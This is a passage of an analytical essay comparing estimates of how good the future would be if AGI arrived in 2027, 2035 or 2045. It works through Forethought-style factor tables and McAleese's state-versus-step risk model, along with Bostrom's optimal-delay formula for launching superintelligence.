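But this factor changes little between dates. Most of the peak comes from the third and fourth factors, which both researchers largely guessed. The table shows how much each factor raises or lowers K from one date to the next.

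| Change in K due to | Mia, 2027 to 2035 | Mia, 2035 to 2045 | Will, 2027 to 2035 | Will, 2035 to 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | +5% | −6% | +8% | −7% |
| Other catastrophes | −1% | −1% | −2% | −2% |
| Values | +14% | −15% | +22% | −30% |
| Reflection and bargaining | +10% | −27% | +21% | −4% |

Chinese dominance and concentrated power also affect the third factor. Even if more than 20 people share control, there might be only 100, and a smaller group is less likely to include anyone with good values. Will thinks this outcome is much more likely if China dominates. Both researchers also expect an open society to be better at reflection.

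But they don't attribute the whole decline to China. On long timelines, Mia worries more about AI-driven propaganda and unwanted changes in people's values. She also reasons that a society that survived a sudden transition in 2027 must have been unusually competent, because a gentler transition in 2045 would be easier to survive.

If China's chance of dominance in 2045 is still only 10%, and the United States has 75%, Mia's first factor rises from 75% to about 90%, but K reaches only 0.19, still below both earlier dates. If her factors for values and reflection also stay at their 2035 levels, K rises to 0.30 and 2045 becomes the best of the three dates. So the assumption about China can change which date ranks best, but only through its effect on values and reflection, the two factors that are hardest to estimate.

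### Objections to the assumption about China

One reader objected that Forethought hardly explains why the United States should lose its lead. America may have been lucky so far, and that luck shouldn't be expected to last, but a leader can also use its lead to stay ahead. Forethought does suggest that American control over the supply of advanced chips may not last, and that a late surge in AI progress is more likely to depend on building chip factories quickly, which China may do better.

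Some decline in America's chances is reasonable to expect, because a 95% chance of winning can fall much further than it can rise. Will's estimate of a fall to 50% by 2045 is a much stronger claim. He assigns the rest of the probability to China, although nineteen years is long enough for another country or an international project to take the lead.

Chinese dominance might also be less harmful than the figures imply. Mia suggested that competition between persuasive ideas after AGI could be so fierce that only a state with tight control over information would avoid being captured by one. Will accepted this as a point in China's favour, though he still thinks the best ideas are more likely to win in an open society. Either country's political system could also change before 2045. For example, a 1970 forecast of how the Soviet Union would govern in 1992 would have been wrong because the country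 had dissolved by then.

### How firm the ranking is

Mia and Will initially expected long timelines to have the best futures, because short ones seemed so chaotic. After doing the calculation, they no longer thought this was obvious. They warn that they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day.

K for 2027 would rise to 0.28, just above K for 2035, if Mia raised her 2027 estimates slightly, from 57% to 63% for values and from 50% to 60% for reflection. She calls both original figures "illegible guesses".

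Both researchers put 2035 first, but this is only weak confirmation because they worked together and share most of their reasons. Mia's estimates of K are about four to five times Will's, mainly because he thinks very few people have values that would lead to a near-best future. If Will is right, a small change in who holds power could matter enormously, but neither researcher estimated how easily anyone could make such a change.

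### What the calculation leaves out

K is an average, so it can't show whether outcomes are more widely spread in 2045 than in 2027. Will's values for those two dates are almost equal, but the futures behind them could be very different. If we treat K as the chance of a near-best future, the variance of that yes-or-no result is K(1 − K), which for Mia is 0.17, 0.20 and 0.13. But this scores every other future as zero, from extinction to a comfortable, mediocre oligarchy, and most of the variety that extra years might bring is among those futures.

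It also has no separate term for selection or for gradual disempowerment. The reflection factor would cover some of the damage, because it includes ideas that change people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. But competition could also push companies and armies away from what people want without changing anyone's values. Mia and Will originally had a fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future once the other four had gone right. They set it to 1 for every date, which assumes that a longer wait gives competition no more opportunity to do harm.

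A simple test is to let that factor fall with time. If it lowers only the 2045 value, the order doesn't change, because 2045 is already last for both researchers. But competition that does harm by 2045 would probably have done some by 2035. In the next table, the loss is assumed to build up at a steady yearly rate from the end of 2027, so a loss of 20% by 2045 means 9% by 2035, and a loss of 50% means 27%.

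| Loss by 2045 | Mia: 2027, 2035, 2045 | Will: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.210, 0.275, 0.157 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.042 |
| 20% | 0.210, 0.249, 0.125 | 0.044, 0.062, 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.210, 0.202, 0.078 | 0.044, 0.050, 0.021 |

On both Mia's and Will's figures, 2035 still comes first if selection causes a 20% loss by 2045. At a 50% loss, 2027 comes first on Mia's figures but not on Will's. The switch from 2035 to 2027 happens at a loss of about 3.3% a year for Mia and 5.4% for Will, or 45% and 63% by 2045. If selection works more slowly than this, 2035 stays first. The extra years might also produce treaties and inspectors that the two researchers have not counted, but these would have to raise the value of the 2045 future by 75% on Mia's figures, or 62% on Will's, for it to match 2035.

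The harm from competition might instead come after AGI arrives. Will expects the chance that any country becomes dominant to fall from 90% in 2027 to 60% in 2045. He counts this as good because it makes concentrated power less likely, but it also makes rivals more likely to keep competing. Among the futures in which he expects no extreme concentration of power, the share with no dominant country rises from about 12% in 2027 to 29% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. If continued competition halved the value of those futures (an invented figure), his values of K for the three years would become 0.041, 0.058 and 0.032. The years would stay in the same order, but the gap between 2027 and 2045 would grow from 4% to almost 30%.

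### State risk and the risk of the step itself

On Forethought's figures, waiting is not very dangerous in itself. Mia's estimate of the chance of avoiding other catastrophes falls by 2 percentage points between 2027 and 2045, which is a state risk of about 0.12% a year. Will's falls by 3 points, or about 0.17% a year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (Stephen McAleese, 2022) uses a simpler model to compare this kind of risk directly with what safety researchers could achieve in the meantime.

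McAleese separates state risk from *step risk*, also called transition risk, which is the risk from a single event such as the creation of superintelligence. McAleese guesses that the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something comparably bad and permanent) would have been 50% if superintelligence had arrived in 2022, and that each further year of research lowers it by about 1 percentage point. Asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics together add about 0.003% a year, by Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*. On these estimates, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

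Other new technologies are a greater concern. Ord's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers add up to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence might prevent such disasters, which is some reason to build it first. McAleese concludes that delay is probably still better unless these other risks are larger than the risk from AI or are growing.

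The case for delay is stronger than that on the model's own numbers. Eighteen years of research would lower the risk from AI from 50% to 32%. Even if the full 8% risk from other dangers fell within those years, the total risk would be about 37%. The other dangers would have to reach about 26% for an immediate launch to be as safe as waiting.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that a year of waiting produces a year of useful research. If research reduced the risk from AI by only 0.1 percentage points a year, a 3.5% risk from other dangers over the same eighteen years would reverse the result. McAleese expects progress to be roughly steady, but acknowledges that diminishing returns could slow it and that research becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer. Delay could also let computer hardware accumulate until small teams with no safety staff could afford to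 build a dangerous system.

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner apply the same distinction to technological progress in general. In their work on growth and existential risk, the effect of speed depends on where the danger comes from. If a dangerous stage of technology carries a 1% risk a year, passing through it in ten years instead of twenty lowers the total risk from 18% to about 10%. If the danger comes instead from ten new inventions, each with a 2% chance of causing disaster when it first appears, the total risk is 18% at any speed, as long as speed doesn't change the risk from each invention. If haste doubles that risk, the total rises to 34%.

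Their case for speed also relies on richer societies being willing to spend more on safety, which they should be because extra consumption matters less to their members and survival matters more. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises an earlier paper in which Aschenbrenner, writing alone, argues that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing their use. Faster growth can shorten this period.

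The argument for speed holds if most of the danger is state risk and governments respond sensibly to it. AGI fits those conditions poorly. McAleese and Forethought both attribute far more of the danger to the transition to AGI than to the years before it, and racing companies may not spend their new wealth on safety. Delaying AGI alone also differs from slowing all technology, because biologists would keep finding new ways to make pathogens during the delay.

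### Bostrom's optimal delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die each day, and the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

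He then lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let p₀ be the risk of an immediate launch, m₀ the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g), and the best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best. The table gives the delay in years for several combinations.

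| Risk of launching now | 1% of remaining risk removed a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 31 | 15 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research is fairly slow. If research is very fast, the work is soon done. If research is extremely slow and the risk is moderate, the small improvement from waiting doesn't justify the deaths in the meantime.

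McAleese's one percentage point out of 50 is 2% of the remaining risk, and at that rate Bostrom's formula favours an immediate launch, whereas McAleese favours waiting. Both start with the same danger and the same initial rate of research. They disagree because Bostrom counts ordinary deaths during the wait, which in his model are 2.5% of living people a year, roughly 800 times McAleese's state risk.

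Bostrom's decision to count only living people therefore matters more than any of his other inputs. He also cites a model by Damon Binder (2021) that leaves out ordinary deaths and compares the risk of the launch with the background risk to humanity. In that model, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly background risk. With a starting launch risk of 50%, research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and the 0.12% yearly background risk implied by Mia's figures, the best delay is about 36 years, compared with 9 in Bostrom's model.

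Bostrom leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. But many living people care whether their grandchildren and humanity survive, and would accept some extra risk of dying to protect them. He replies that young people also care about their parents and grandparents, who need superintelligence sooner, so concern for relatives may roughly cancel out. This answers the concern about families but not the wish for humanity to continue.

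He models the rate of research more realistically by dividing the wait into two periods. Before AGI exists, researchers must study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, good progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for between a few months and a few years once AGI exists. If people could also control the length of the earlier period, it would often be best to shorten it.

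On this view, the long wait before AGI, which accounts for most of the difference between the 2027 and 2045 timelines, improves safety much less than a short wait afterwards. That conclusion again depends on counting ordinary deaths. On Binder's approach, there is no hurry to reach AGI as long as research makes some progress and the background risk stays low.

Bostrom also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Researchers test it repeatedly, launch early if it keeps passing, and keep working if it fails. This lets them adjust the launch date to the results, which a date fixed in advance doesn't allow, but it helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay after a bad result. His tests are also crude, and can distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

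All these delays depend on somebody being able to decide when to launch. Bostrom accepts that nobody has full control, and that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful developers or create an authoritarian body to enforce it. He sees fewer such problems if the leading company uses its own lead to delay, but puts that lead at only a few months.

Competition can also change how quickly waiting reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, and careful developers would remove 10% of the remaining risk each year, while developers who put nearly all their effort into racing would remove 1%. In Bostrom's model, the best delay drops from nine years to zero. In McAleese's model, waiting would still help, but waiting eighteen years would lower the risk only to about 42%, instead of 8%.
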